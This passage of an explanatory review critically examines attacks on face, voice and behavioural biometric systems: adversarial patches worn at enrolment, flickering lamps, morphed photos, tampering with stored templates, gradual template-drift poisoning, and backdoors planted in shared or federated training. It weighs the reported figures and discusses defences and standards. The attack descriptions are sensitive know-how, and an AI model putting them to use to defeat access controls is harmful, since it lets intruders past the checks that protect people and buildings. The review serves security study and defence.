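Early identity pruning also has to run during training from scratch, so it can help an honest vendor whose data supplier is dishonest. It can't help a customer who buys a finished extractor or a vendor that starts from someone else's poisoned weights. In those cases, the researchers suggest comparing the outputs of two models, the same kind of check as in the previous section, but they didn't test this comparison against all-to-one backdoors.

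## What can an attacker do at enrolment without touching the model?

An office with a sound network can still admit strangers, because the door opens for anyone who resembles a stored template. Suppose Chloe wants to let in her friend Dan, who isn't enrolled. His embedding is (−0.6, −0.8, 0) and her normal template is (0.6, −0.8, 0), so he scores only 0.28 against it, below the threshold of 0.5. But if the system stores (0, −1, 0), halfway between their embeddings, under her name, both of them pass.

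| Template under Chloe's name | Chloe's new picture | Dan's picture |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine: (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Manipulated: (0, −1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The network's weights are the same in both rows. Ana and Ben can come and go as before, so nobody has an obvious reason to suspect anything.

Chloe could produce such a template by wearing something on her face when she enrols, or by submitting a photograph that blends her face with Dan's. Somebody who can write to the template database could put his own template under Ana's name without Chloe's help.

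### A patch worn once

*UniID* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an insider who wears a printed patch while enrolling. His accomplices give him photographs of themselves, which he uses to design a pattern that pulls his embedding towards the average of theirs. After that one session, he and his accomplices can all enter under his name without any disguise.

In one example with a threshold of 0.24, two accomplices scored 0.20 and 0.18 against the insider's ordinary picture, and 0.43 and 0.31 against the picture with the patch. The insider's own scores fell by only about 0.1, so he could still get in.

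The geometry that ruled out a universal key also limits how many people can share one template. At the office door's threshold of 0.5, a template can match at most three people whose embeddings are at right angles to one another, so Chloe could share hers with two friends. At 0.24, the threshold for four of the six networks that Wu and colleagues tested, the limit is 17 people. Accomplices who look alike can exceed this limit, but a small patch can move an embedding only a limited distance, so the number is usually lower in practice.

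The researchers first tested the attack on digital pictures, with full knowledge of each network. They picked 100 insiders from each of two public datasets and counted an attack as successful only if every accomplice matched. Averaged over the six networks, the attack succeeded 99.1 per cent of the time with one accomplice, 69.4 per cent with three and 11.3 per cent with ten.

These rates depend on finding suitable accomplices. The selection method favoured people who resembled the insider and each other, and it drew them from datasets of 5,749 and 10,177 people, which are larger pools than most gangs can recruit from. In an earlier trial with ten people picked at random, the attack worked for 22.2 per cent of pairs, 3.3 per cent of trios and no larger groups. That trial also used a simpler method and a less effective spot on the face, which probably explains some of the difference.

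Wu and colleagues then attacked two commercial products, Face++ and ArcSoft, without knowing how they worked. The physical test had 20 volunteers, and the insider wore a patch 7 centimetres wide across the eyebrow and nose.

| Accomplices | Face++, digital | ArcSoft, digital | Face++, physical | ArcSoft, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 86% | 87% | 86% |
| 2 | 45% | 27% | 41% | 47% |
| 3 | 20% | 12% | 2% or less | 2% or less |

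The paper's headline success rate of 79 per cent, for two accomplices and an unknown network, comes from a research model, ArcFace-18. The attack succeeded less often against both commercial products. Its success rate also fell to nearly 10 per cent under lighting of 600 lux, about twice the usual indoor level.

### A patch that anyone can wear

FIBA, the attack in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, also needs an insider who enrols wearing a patch, but everyone who later wants to pass as the insider must wear the same patch. It covers the area around the eyes, which extractors rely on heavily to tell people apart. The insider doesn't need to know who the attackers are or have photographs of them. The researchers imagine a student who enrols at a university this way and then sells copies of the patch.

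In the same paper, the attack worked less often without the bad template. When the insider enrolled normally and only the attackers wore a patch, designed to make them resemble him, the attack succeeded 82 to 97 per cent of the time on the network used to design the patch and 0.2 to 85 per cent of the time on five others. With the patch on both faces, and designed from the same photographs as before, the attack succeeded every time on the first network and at least 92 per cent of the time on the others.

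Five commercial services gave very different results. The digital test used 500 pictures, and the physical test paired each of five insiders with each of five attackers, for 25 pairs.

| Service | Digital | Physical enrolment and login |
|---|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 100% | 96% |
| Face++ | 100% | 96% |
| Alibaba | 99.6% | 56% |
| Tencent | 42.7% | 32% |
| Huawei | 18.6% | 8% |

The researchers also tried three door terminals, made by Hikvision, MoreDian and SenseTime, all with liveness checks. Attackers could adjust the patch up to three times. The attack worked for all 25 pairs on one terminal, 13 on another and 5 on the third. It isn't clear which brand resisted the attack best, because the main text and the appendix match the terminal labels to different brands. The paper also gives 13 out of 25 as 42 per cent, when it is 52.

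When the attackers added an ordinary face mask, all 25 pairs matched on every terminal. The researchers explain that the mask hides the rest of the face, so the match depends on the patch. That is plausible, but they don't report how often strangers matched with a mask and no patch, so some of the effect may come from the terminals' tolerance of masks.

FIBA's reported resistance to changes in lighting and camera angle is also less impressive than it sounds. The researchers simulated both changes by editing photographs, and only about a quarter of attempts worked in Le Roux and colleagues' full pipelines.

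The two attacks suit different groups. In physical tests, UniID supported one or two accomplices and practically no more, but they could walk up to the camera looking normal. FIBA has no built-in limit on the number of attackers, although only five took part in each physical test. Each attacker must wear a conspicuous patch on every visit, which would be risky at a door with a guard.

### Light that the victim doesn't notice

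In UniID and FIBA, the insider gives away his own access. *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) instead describes an attack on a victim who enrols honestly. The attacker installs a lamp that flickers too fast for people to see. Many cameras record an image line by line, so the flicker shows up as stripes across the face. If Ana enrols under this lamp, the stripes affect her template, and the attacker can later try to pass as her under the same kind of light.

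Some of the tests retrained the network on the registered pictures, which makes them attacks on training, but the verification tests did not change the network. In simulation, coloured stripes succeeded 82 to 88 per cent of the time against one research model and two commercial systems, with up to three attempts allowed.

With real lamps, the rate fell to between 10 and 40 per cent. Only five people took part, making ten pairs, so each setting had one to four successes. The lamp was about half a metre from the phone that took the pictures. In one setting, the success rate was 20 per cent at one metre and zero at a metre and a half. At an office door, the attacker would need to place a strong lamp very close to the camera twice, once when Ana enrols and again when he arrives.

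### How often is enrolment unsupervised?

UniID and FIBA both depend on the insider enrolling with a patch on his face without anyone objecting. To check whether this is realistic, Wu and colleagues surveyed 52 people who had used face recognition. Twelve had enrolled by uploading a photograph, 25 by having one taken on the spot and 15 by both methods. Forty-four said nobody had supervised them.

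This is weak evidence about offices. The 52 respondents were volunteers, and even with a random sample of that size, the true share of unsupervised users could be anywhere from about 72 to 92 per cent. The three published questions also didn't cover what kind of system people had enrolled in. Someone who had only set up a payment app at home would count as unsupervised, but that isn't evidence of how a bank enrols its staff.

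The FIBA researchers extended the survey with 80 volunteers, 73 of whom had used face recognition, and found that supervision was rare at both enrolment and login. Most of the volunteers were students from the researchers' surroundings, and 84 per cent were between 20 and 30. The two surveys make it plausible that some organisations leave enrolment unsupervised, but they can't show how many do.

Wu and colleagues also assume, "to the best of our knowledge", that no person or software checks uploaded photographs. They name Hikvision and Invixium as companies whose products accept uploads, but don't report testing which photographs those products reject.

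### Blended photographs

A morph is a realistic photograph that blends the faces of two or more people. It works like the halfway template in the table above and becomes less effective as more faces are added. Unlike a patch, it leaves nothing odd on the face for a clerk to notice. Wu and colleagues write that morphs have fooled both human experts and recognition systems.

They also argue that an attacker can use a morph only by hijacking the system's digital input. But they overlook systems that let users upload their own pictures, which 27 of the 52 people in their survey had done.

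Passport applications have the same weakness wherever applicants supply the photograph. An accomplice applies with a morph that looks enough like him to satisfy the clerk, and the other person in the morph can then try to travel on a genuine passport. In 2018 the German activist group Peng! announced that it had obtained a German passport with a picture blending an activist's face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. The case shows that a passport office can miss a morph, though it doesn't show that two people could have used the passport at a border.

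### Writing to the database

An attacker who can change the stored templates doesn't need a patch or a morph. In August 2019 the security researchers Noam Rotem and Ran Locar reported that they had gained access to the exposed online database of BioStar 2, an access-control system made by the South Korean company Suprema. Rotem said they could change data and add new users, so an intruder might have attached his own fingerprint to somebody else's account. Suprema secured the database that month.

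In 2024 the security company Kaspersky described 24 vulnerabilities in a popular ZKTeco terminal, which let attackers read or modify the list of users. Biometric Update's *Kaspersky finds critical vulnerabilities in ZKTeco biometric access control terminal* reports that one of them allows changes to the biometric database. Another let an intruder in with a specially made QR code, without a template. These readers can store thousands of face templates, and Kaspersky says nuclear plants and hospitals are among the places that use them. The company told the manufacturer before publishing its findings, but that doesn't show that ZKTeco fixed the vulnerabilities or that its customers installed any fix.

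Employees use Windows Hello for Business to sign in to company networks. Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business* (2025), a blog post by the German security firm ERNW, describes a test on a PC with two enrolled users, one of them a local administrator. The researchers used administrator rights to swap the account identifiers attached to the two users' templates. The administrator's face then unlocked the other user's company account, and vice versa.

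All the information needed to derive the template database's encryption key is on the same PC as the database. An administrator can therefore decrypt the database, change it and update the value meant to reveal tampering. According to Insinuator, protecting the key with the PC's security chip wouldn't solve this, because Windows has to read the templates before the user has supplied any secret, and an attacker with the same rights could do the same.

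A later post in Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business* series shows that the attacker doesn't need to be enrolled on the victim's PC. He can create a template of his face on any machine and plant it in the victim's account. He still needs administrator rights on the victim's PC, which a stranger is unlikely to have but a member of the IT department may well have.

ERNW reported the swap to Microsoft but didn't expect a fix, because Microsoft already offers the hardened mode, Enhanced Sign-in Security. The analysis by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), published a year later, found that without this mode a privileged attacker could potentially modify enrolment records, according to SC Media's *German government report details Windows Hello for Business biometric security limitations* (2026). ERNW did the work for the BSI, so this is not independent confirmation. The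 analysis covered a 2021 edition of Windows 10, so it doesn't show how current versions behave.

### Which checks would stop these attacks?

A guard who watches people enrol may well notice a patch across the eyebrow and nose. Wu and colleagues suggest that guards might not recognise it as an attack, but they didn't test this with guards. Taking the picture on the spot also prevents applicants from submitting a morph. Germany moved in this direction in May 2025, when it began requiring passport photographs to be taken at the office or sent there electronically by an approved provider. Supervision would do little against Li and colleagues' lamp, because guards can't see it flicker.

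Automatic checks on the picture have had mixed results. When Wu and colleagues tried existing methods of detecting patches, UniID still succeeded 79 per cent of the time with one accomplice, compared with 97 to 100 per cent on the same network without the checks. These methods were designed for general image classifiers, so one built for faces might do better. Two commercial face detectors still found a face in 80 to 100 per cent of pictures with the FIBA patch. Software that removes stripes cut the success rate of the coloured stripes on the research model from 82 to 53 per cent, but also slightly reduced the victim's own success rate.

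A stricter matching threshold helps, but it also rejects many legitimate users. On one network, UniID could still work with one accomplice at a threshold of 0.6, where the system rejected nearly 40 per cent of legitimate users. FIBA instead tested retraining an extractor to keep faces with a patch apart. This worked at first, but as training continued, the network's ordinary accuracy collapsed and the defence failed too.

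A simpler check would be to have somebody watch each new user try the door with nothing on their face. This would probably expose FIBA, because the stored template mostly reflects the patch, which the insider is expected to wear at every login. It wouldn't expose UniID, because the insider's own face still scores well above the threshold.

Some systems search the database for duplicates before they accept a new template. If two insiders enrolled with the same FIBA patch, their templates should match, and the search would flag the second one. It would miss Chloe's template in the example above, because Dan isn't enrolled and the template resembles nobody else's in the database. It would also miss a template that an attacker writes directly to the database, unless the operator regularly checks all stored templates for duplicates. None of these studies tested a duplicate search, so we don't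 know how well it works against real patches.

The FIBA researchers also recommend combining face recognition with a PIN. This would help against the lamp attack, since Ana hasn't told the attacker her PIN, but an insider who shares his template can share his PIN too. Their advice to make people remove face masks at login has better support, given how masks affected the three terminals.

Protecting the database matters most against people with administrator rights. ERNW's Tillmann Osswald, whom BornCity quotes from The Register, called Enhanced Sign-in Security "very effective" against the planted template. However, ERNW's own ThinkPads, then about a year and a half old, couldn't use it because they lacked a secure camera sensor. Since August 2026 it has also supported compatible external fingerprint readers, according to Windows Central's *Windows Hello vs. Enhanced Sign‑in Security*, so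 owners of PCs without that sensor can use it if they switch from face to fingerprint. Enhanced Sign-in Security doesn't help against an insider with a patch, because the template it protects would be bad from the start.

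## What if the system keeps learning after deployment?

A template that was sound at enrolment can become corrupted later if the system updates it with samples from everyday use. An attacker can get the system to accept a series of disguised samples as Ana's, each a little more like him than the last, without an insider or access to her enrolment. The network's weights don't change in this attack. In some other designs, everyday use does change the weights, so an attacker could again poison a model that other people rely on.

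### Drift on a line

A single number is enough to show how a template drifts. Suppose Ana's template is at 0 and the attacker's face is at 3. The system accepts any sample within 1 of the template, then moves the template a tenth of the way towards it:

new template = 0.9 × old template + 0.1 × sample

The template starts at 0, and the attacker's own face is too far from it to be accepted, so he disguises himself to produce a sample at 1, the furthest point the system will accept. The template moves to 0.1. His next sample can be at 1.1, which moves the template to 0.2. After 20 accepted samples the template is at 2, and he can get in without a disguise.

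| Accepted samples | Template | Distance to Ana | Distance to attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 1.1 (rejected) | 1.9 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 2.0 (rejected) | 1.0 (accepted) |

The system locks Ana out after the 11th sample, well before it lets the attacker in. She would probably complain or enrol again, which would undo his work.

Her ordinary visits also hinder him. If she signs in after each of his samples, she pulls the template back towards 0, and it never gets past 1. But if he manages two samples for each of her visits, the template passes 1 in the seventh round. The system then starts rejecting her, so her visits no longer pull the template back.

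The number of samples he needs depends heavily on the update rule. If the template is instead a plain average of every sample so far, starting with ten from enrolment, each new sample counts for less than the one before, and he needs 68 instead of 20. If he starts at 5 instead of 3, he needs 40 samples under the fixed-weight rule and about 560 under the plain average. He needs only two samples, one at 1 and one at 2, if the system stores samples separately and compares a new picture with the closest one. Ana can still get in, because her own samples remain in the template.

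### The first attacks on template updates

*Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012) appears to have been the first paper to point out this weakness in biometrics. They tested both averaging rules on webcam pictures of 40 people, using an older recognition method based on principal component analysis, and simulated all 1,560 pairings of attacker and victim.

With the fixed-weight rule, an attacker's chance of acceptance rose from about 1 per cent to between 10 and 20 per cent after five samples, and to nearly 50 per cent for most victims after ten. The victims could still get in about as often after five samples as before the attack, but not after ten. The plain average was much harder to poison, though the attacker's chances still rose noticeably within a few samples.

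They also derived the minimum number of samples needed to replace a template completely. For a template that averages n samples, the minimum is n × D/r with fixed weights and n × (e^(D/r) − 1) with the plain average, where D is the distance between the two people and r is the largest distance the system accepts for an update. In the line example, the minimums are 30 and 191. The printed formulas use the threshold score instead of r, which must be a mistake because it would make a stricter system easier to poison.

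The researchers had set an update threshold so strict that no impostor in a separate set of pictures met it. As a result, most templates never changed in normal use, and the system gained little from its ability to learn. The threshold didn't stop the attacker, because he knew exactly where it was and placed each sample just inside it.

That attacker knew the victim's template, the features and both thresholds, and could submit any fake face, for example on paper. The simulation also left out genuine visits by the victim, which the line example suggests can stall an attack.

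*Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (2013), by the same team, extended the attack to other matching methods and to several templates per person, with a less well-informed attacker. *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) illustrates the more realistic case with one attacker and one victim. The attacker doesn't know the victim's template but finds a photograph, perhaps on a social network, that is similar enough for the system to accept as an update. This attacker needed more samples than one with full knowledge, but still had a high chance of getting in about halfway through the attack. The victim soon had trouble getting in, but Roli and colleagues expected that using several templates per person would reduce this side effect.

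Lovisotto and colleagues criticised these assumptions seven years later. In the 2013 work, the attacker's photograph was the one in the test set closest to the victim's template, so in practice an attacker would need a large collection to choose from. They also objected to the assumption that fake images could bypass liveness checks, because an attacker who could submit such images could get in at any time with a picture of the victim and wouldn't need to poison anything.

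| Assumption | 2012 | 2013 | Lovisotto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's template | Known | Known, or a closely matching photograph | Unknown; any one photograph the system accepts |
| Recognition method | Principal components | Several matchers | Deep networks |
| Attacker's samples | Fake faces | Fake faces | His own face in specially coloured glasses |
| Rejected attempts | Not counted | Not counted | Counted |
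| Victim's own access | Falls during the attack | Falls during the attack | Hardly changes |

### A new pair of glasses for every visit

In Lovisotto and colleagues' attack, the attacker computes a series of colour patterns for glasses frames. The weakest patterns barely change his embedding, and stronger ones move it towards the victim's. He starts with a pattern strong enough for the system to accept him as the victim. Once the system has added that sample to the victim's template, a weaker pattern is enough for the next one, and eventually the system accepts him without the glasses.

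The attacker can't see how close his samples are to the threshold, and rejected attempts might lock the phone or attract attention. He therefore practises on other people's photographs to learn which patterns the system is likely to accept. When he used this method, the system accepted 79 to 83 per cent of his samples.

The researchers took 500 people from a test set, used 100 of them to set thresholds, and divided the rest into attackers and victims. They ran the attack on 1,000 random pairs and counted it as successful when the system accepted at least half of the pictures of the attacker without glasses. The table gives the results for FaceNet when every stored sample had equal weight.

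| How the system compares samples | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the average | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| With the closest stored sample | 40% | 93% | 95% |
| With a one-class support vector machine | 6% | 35% | 81% |

Comparison with the closest sample was the weakest method, as it was on the line. Across three networks and all the comparison methods, including versions that gave recent samples more weight, the attack's success rate after ten attempts ranged from 71 to 100 per cent. The system rejected victims about as often as before, mainly because it started with ten of their samples and kept them.

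These rates assume that the attacker knows the network. When he designed the glasses on a substitute network, the attack succeeded in about 15 per cent of cases overall, ranging from 5 to 30 per cent depending on the combination. It usually failed at the first step, because the attacker has to pass as the victim once before he can poison the template. In 85 per cent of pairs, the glasses never produced a sample that the system would accept, while only 2 per cent failed because ten samples weren't enough.

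Even this attacker had an advantage, because he could still practise on the target system without penalty. Someone who wants to break into a phone could buy the same model and experiment at home, but that would be harder with the biometric lock on an office door.

Lovisotto and colleagues accounted for physical limits by favouring printable colours and patterns that worked across many photographs of the attacker. However, they added the glasses digitally and didn't test a printed pair in front of a camera. The system they tested used the same threshold for accepting a person and updating the template, and never deleted a sample, both of which help the attacker.

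### Detecting a steady drift

An attacker has to keep moving the template in the same direction, towards himself. Genuine changes should be less consistent, since Ana might turn her head one day and stand in poor light the next. Lovisotto and colleagues built a detector that measures the direction from the centre of the template to each new sample, and flags two consecutive updates if their directions are too similar. The system then removes the flagged updates from the template.

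The detector was tested on more than 1.1 million genuine updates, with its threshold set so that it missed poisoned updates as often as it flagged genuine ones.

| Genuine change | FaceNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 6.8% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Facial hair | 7.6% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Head position | 6.3% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Glasses | 14.3% | 14.6% | 11.3% |
| All together | 7.7% | 7.9% | 5.4% |

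By the second injected sample, the detector had caught more than 99 per cent of attacks, and the system still accepted less than 6 per cent of the attacker's undisguised pictures.

This defence also rejects some updates from genuine users. A false alarm doesn't lock Ana out, but her template stops following changes in her appearance. False alarms are most common for people who wear glasses, especially sunglasses, because glasses shift every picture in much the same direction. At a rate of 7.7 per cent, about nine in ten users would have at least one false alarm in 30 checks, if the checks were independent. The system could quietly discard the flagged updates, but it couldn't reasonably alert a guard every time. The real rate may be lower, because the test grouped similar pictures together, such as all those with a beard, and pictures from everyday visits are more mixed.

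The detector compares only consecutive updates. If Ana's sign-in falls between two of the attacker's visits, his samples are no longer consecutive. Lovisotto and colleagues don't report testing this case.

A system could also compare every proposed update with the original enrolment instead of the current template. On the line, the averaged template could never move past 1, and the attacker at 3 would still be rejected. But the template also couldn't follow a large genuine change. Lovisotto and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier defence that kept templates within a fixed region, because a new beard can move a person's samples outside it.

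### Which products update templates?

Several consumer products keep learning after deployment. Google's *Unlock your Pixel device with your face* explains that a Pixel phone uses pictures from Face Unlock to update the stored face model, which never leaves the phone. The page doesn't specify how closely a picture must match the model before the phone uses it for an update. Apple says Touch ID expands its map of a fingerprint over time. Google's home cameras automatically save recent examples of familiar faces, according to an announcement quoted by 9to5Google.

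Windows Hello gives the user more control over updates. Microsoft's *Windows Hello common issues and troubleshooting tips* describes an "Improve Recognition" option that adds another face template. Lovisotto and colleagues report that Windows asks for a PIN or password before such an update, so an attacker with only a pair of glasses couldn't start one.

According to Apple, Face ID can learn in two ways. After a successful match, the phone may keep the new representation for a limited number of further matches. If a match fails but comes fairly close, and the user enters the passcode straight afterwards, the phone takes another picture and adds it to the template. It discards this addition after a limited number of matches, or sooner if the user stops matching it. A poisoned sample would therefore expire, unlike in Lovisotto and colleagues' experiments, though an attacker who kept unlocking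 the phone might be able to renew it. Face ID also uses infrared and depth images, so results for coloured glasses in ordinary photographs don't show that the same attack would work on an iPhone.

Entering the passcode after a failed match has already added another person's face to a template. In 2017, two brothers who weren't identical twins posted a video in which both unlocked the same iPhone X. BGR's *Video Of Face ID Failing To Tell Brothers Apart Is Actually Misleading* reports their later explanation that the second brother failed at first, then entered the passcode many times until the phone adapted to him. This required a fairly similar face and the passcode, which already gave him access to the phone. But Apple doesn't list changing the passcode among the events that delete the added data, so a face added this way might keep working for a while after the owner changes the passcode.

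Voice profiles can drift in the same way. Apple's *Personalized Hey Siri* describes an early version of the feature that stops a phone from waking when somebody else says "Hey Siri". The phone stored five voice embeddings at enrolment and added one after each accepted request until it had 40. It accepted a request if the new embedding was similar enough, on average, to the stored ones. Up to 35 of the 40 could therefore come from other people whose requests the phone wrongly accepted. Apple warned that if this happened often enough early on, the phone might reject its owner, accept other people, or both. An attacker could no longer alter the profile once it was full.

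### Learning a user's behaviour

In some designs, each user gets a small classifier on top of a fixed network. *Fishy Faces* (Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on one such system, which trained a support vector machine on FaceNet features. A single crafted image in the classifier's training data could push its error rate above 50 per cent. According to Lovisotto and colleagues, the attacker had to know the victim's template and control the training data, which is far more knowledge and control than someone at a phone's camera has.

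Researchers have proposed similar learning for behavioural authentication, which checks how a person types, taps or holds a phone. If the phone keeps adjusting to its owner, anyone who holds it while it is unlocked could supply some of the training data. The guides from Apple, Google and Microsoft don't describe a behavioural classifier. Google's help page doesn't specify whether its "face model" is a set of embeddings or a small trained classifier.

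In *Targeted Semi-White-Box Backdoor Attacks in Behavioural Biometric Authentication Systems*, Lahrech, Bennis and colleagues (2026) attacked the shared network instead. They used recordings of 51 people doing four tasks on a phone: typing, reading a text, browsing a picture gallery and tapping. They trained two kinds of network, an LSTM, which processes a sequence step by step, and a 1D-CNN, which looks for short local patterns. Both learned from triplets, as FaceNet does.

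To plant the backdoor, the researchers took samples from other people, inserted a strong constant signal into the last five time steps, and relabelled them as samples of the target user. The attacker doesn't know the weights but has to alter and relabel training triplets, and the target has to be in the training data. An ordinary phone user can't do this, since the training software normally forms the triplets. The paper doesn't give the share of triplets the researchers poisoned, or test whether a person could produce the signal by touching or moving a real phone.

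The attack succeeded 25 to 48 per cent of the time. These figures mean little on their own, because the networks also accepted many impostors who didn't use a trigger.

| Task and network | Ordinary impostors, clean network | Ordinary impostors, poisoned network | Samples with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, LSTM | 16% | 24% | 29% |
| Typing, 1D-CNN | 18% | 27% | 35% |
| Reading, LSTM | 18% | 23% | 31% |
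| Reading, 1D-CNN | 20% | 26% | 36% |
| Gallery, LSTM | 26% | 32% | 25% |
| Gallery, 1D-CNN | 29% | 36% | 30% |
| Tapping, LSTM | 33% | 40% | 41% |
| Tapping, 1D-CNN | 33% | 40% | 48% |

In the gallery task, the trigger reduced the attacker's chance of being accepted. The poisoned LSTM accepted 32 per cent of ordinary impostors but only 25 per cent of samples with the trigger, and the 1D-CNN showed the same pattern. For both networks, the acceptance rate with the trigger was within a percentage point of the rate for ordinary impostors against the clean network, so an attacker would have done about as well by browsing normally on an untampered phone.

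In the other tasks, the trigger raised the acceptance rate by 1 to 10 percentage points over ordinary impostors on the same network. Lahrech and colleagues conclude that simple, repetitive tasks such as tapping are the most vulnerable to backdoors. Tapping had the highest attack success rates, but the clean networks already accepted a third of impostors in that task, and the trigger added only one point for the LSTM. With 51 users and no published margins of error, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

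More clearly, poisoning made the networks worse for everybody. False acceptances rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and acceptance of genuine users fell by 3 to 9. This fits poorly with the claim that the attack largely preserves normal performance, and a vendor could notice the decline by testing its product.

Lahrech and colleagues also argue that their attack is stealthier than evasion attacks, because false acceptances rose even more under evasion. But evasion leaves the network unchanged, so it can't affect how often the network accepts ordinary impostors. The increase under evasion presumably comes from counting the manipulated samples as impostors. If so, it doesn't show what a vendor would see in normal use.

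### Retraining on users' recordings

A vendor can also collect samples from its product and use them to train the next version. Amazon's terms allow this for Rekognition unless the customer opts out, and Apple did it for "Hey Siri". Apple first trained a simple method for producing voice embeddings on speech from 800 users, then trained a neural network on about 150 recorded phrases from each of 16,000 users. Apple could send improved versions to phones in an update, and each phone would rebuild its owner's profile from stored audio.

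During training, the network had one output for each of the 16,000 users, and Apple removed this layer afterwards. A dishonest user whose recordings Apple selected could therefore have contributed altered samples to a shared model's training data, but only under his own label. He would also have been only about 0.006 per cent of the users. Le Roux and colleagues' face backdoor failed at a poison rate of 0.01 per cent, though a limit for faces may not hold for voices. An attacker with many accounts could supply more altered samples if Apple selected those accounts. Apple's article doesn't explain how it chose the users or checked their recordings.

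The consequences would also have been modest. The feature decides whether a phone wakes up, and with the largest network it already accepted 3.2 per cent of impostors. A bank that retrained its voice authentication on customers' calls would have more to lose.

### Training across users' phones

In December 2019, MIT Technology Review reported that Apple was using federated learning to improve its speaker recognition model without collecting users' recordings. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its own audio and sends back only the updated copy. A central server then combines the copies into a new shared model.

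When phones train on their users' recordings and send only model updates to a server, each user can directly influence the weights that everyone receives. Someone could play misleading audio to his phone or, if he controlled its software, send the server any update he liked. The server can't search the recordings for poison because it never receives them.

| Design | Where companies document it | What a user could alter |
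|---|---|---|
| Template updates | Face ID, Touch ID, Pixel Face Unlock, Windows Hello, "Hey Siri" | A template on one device |
| A classifier for each user | Not described in these companies' guides | One user's classifier |
| Retraining on collected samples | Early "Hey Siri"; permitted for Rekognition | Their own samples, if the vendor selects them |
| Federated learning | Speaker recognition for Siri | Local audio; the update too, if they control the phone's software |

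Whether one user's influence matters depends on how many others take part. Many published attacks assume that the attacker controls up to a quarter of the devices. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out that for Google's Gboard keyboard, which has about a billion installations, this would mean 250 million phones. They instead tested attacks with 0.1 per cent of devices training on bad data, or 0.01 per cent sending manipulated updates, which for Gboard would still be 100,000 phones.

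The table gives the shared model's accuracy when the server averaged all updates. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, real applications used only plain averaging at the time.

| Dataset | No attack | Bad data on 0.1% of devices | Manipulated updates from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 (objects) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

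Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, call this highly robust. That description is fair for attacks that use bad data, but on FEMNIST one device in 10,000 reduced accuracy by ten percentage points, which is substantial. Simple defences helped a great deal. When the server limited the size of each update or combined updates in another robust way, even attacks from 1 per cent of devices usually reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Limiting how much data each device can contribute also worked well against bad data.

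They also considered training shared by up to a hundred organisations, such as banks. Bad data did not affect accuracy in this setting, even with plain averaging. They argue that manipulated updates are unlikely too, because the participants have contracts and professionally maintained software, but they base this on a judgement about organisations rather than on an experiment.

The findings may not be conclusive even for attacks on accuracy, because *BadSampler* (2024) presents a later attack designed for the same realistic settings. More importantly for biometrics, Shejwalkar and colleagues used no biometric data and tested only attacks that reduce the model's overall accuracy. Someone who wants to pass as Ana would prefer a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged, so a small loss of accuracy is not evidence that a backdoor would fail.

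*Sample-Independent Federated Learning Backdoor Attack in Speaker Recognition* (Xu, Xu and Zhang, 2024) tests a backdoor on voices and reports 100 per cent success "upon activation". The trigger is a particular value inside the network, not a sound. The attacker finds recordings that produce this value and relabels them as the target person. Later, any speaker whose recording happens to produce the value passes as the target. The attacker can choose how often this happens, for example once in 1,000 recordings, but not when. At that setting, the attacker would need about 1,000 attempts on average to get in, despite the 100 per cent success rate.

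Participation in this experiment also differed from Apple's. The server picked ten participants per round, so one malicious participant made up a tenth of the round. If 0.01 per cent of phones were malicious and each round used 1,000 phones, only about one round in ten would include a malicious phone. Xu and colleagues also describe their attacker as a service provider that can change the whole training process, much more than a phone's owner can do.

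So neither study shows how many phones an attacker would need to plant a useful backdoor in a shared voice or face model. The defences that worked for Shejwalkar and colleagues might also be harder to apply to voices. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* warns that filters for suspicious updates can easily flag updates from genuine speakers whose voices are rare in the training data. Discarding those updates would make the system worse for people it already serves poorly.

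## Do standards, certification and law cover poisoned training?

Certification and the law are not much help to a company that buys a biometric system for an office door and can't inspect the vendor's training data. The main standards for evaluating biometric security deal with impostors, fakes and bad enrolments, and their threat lists don't name training data. The EU's AI Act does name data poisoning, but its high-risk biometric category leaves out systems that people use only to unlock a device or enter a building.

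| Document | Training | Enrolment | Stored templates | Recognition | Later learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC's *Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020) | Not listed | Weak procedures | Only as a help to other attacks | Errors and fakes | Not listed |
| BIO-iTC's *collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2026) | Not listed | PIN or password first; sample quality | Protected storage | Errors; fakes optional | Sample quality, in the 2021 test guide |
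| CEN's *European requirements for biometric products* (2024) | Must differ from test data | False identities and morphs | Not among its attack tests | Impostors and fakes | Repeated accuracy tests |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Poisoned data and models | General duty only | General duty only | Inputs designed to cause errors | Feedback loops |

### Official threat lists

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers poisoned data and poisoned models, but it is a shared vocabulary, not a test that a product can pass.

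The biometric standards lead to tests, but not tests of training. ISO/IEC 19989-1, listed in the table, adapts general security evaluation to biometrics. It adopts a list of ten factors behind common vulnerabilities, including limited accuracy, fakes, family resemblance, weak enrolment procedures and altered biometric data. None of the ten concerns how the developer trained the system.

The closest category to poisoned training is "synthesized wolf biometric samples", which are artificial samples that match many people's templates. An evaluator looking for these might happen to find a backdoor trigger that matches many people, such as the voice clip in *MASTERKEY*. The sticky-note backdoor would be harder to find this way, because people holding the note match only one another.

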